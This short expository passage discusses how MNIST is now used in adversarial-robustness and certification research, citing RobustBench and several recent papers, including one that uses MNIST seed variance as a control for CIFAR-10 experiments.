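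Researchers studying adversarial training seem to have largely moved on from MNIST. RobustBench has separate rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version) and ImageNet, but none for MNIST, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* presents its main results on the two CIFAR datasets. Researchers working on certification still use MNIST regularly because proofs take so much computation. Examples include the 2026 studies by Kaulen, Melis, Maleki and their colleagues. Recent experiments on subliminal learning also use MNIST. These examples don't show what share of new papers depend on it.

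Some researchers now use MNIST mainly as a control. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports that results hardly varied across MNIST networks trained from five different random starts, and then uses a single start for each CIFAR-10 network. This saved a lot of computing, but it assumes that random starts matter as little for photographs as they do for digits.
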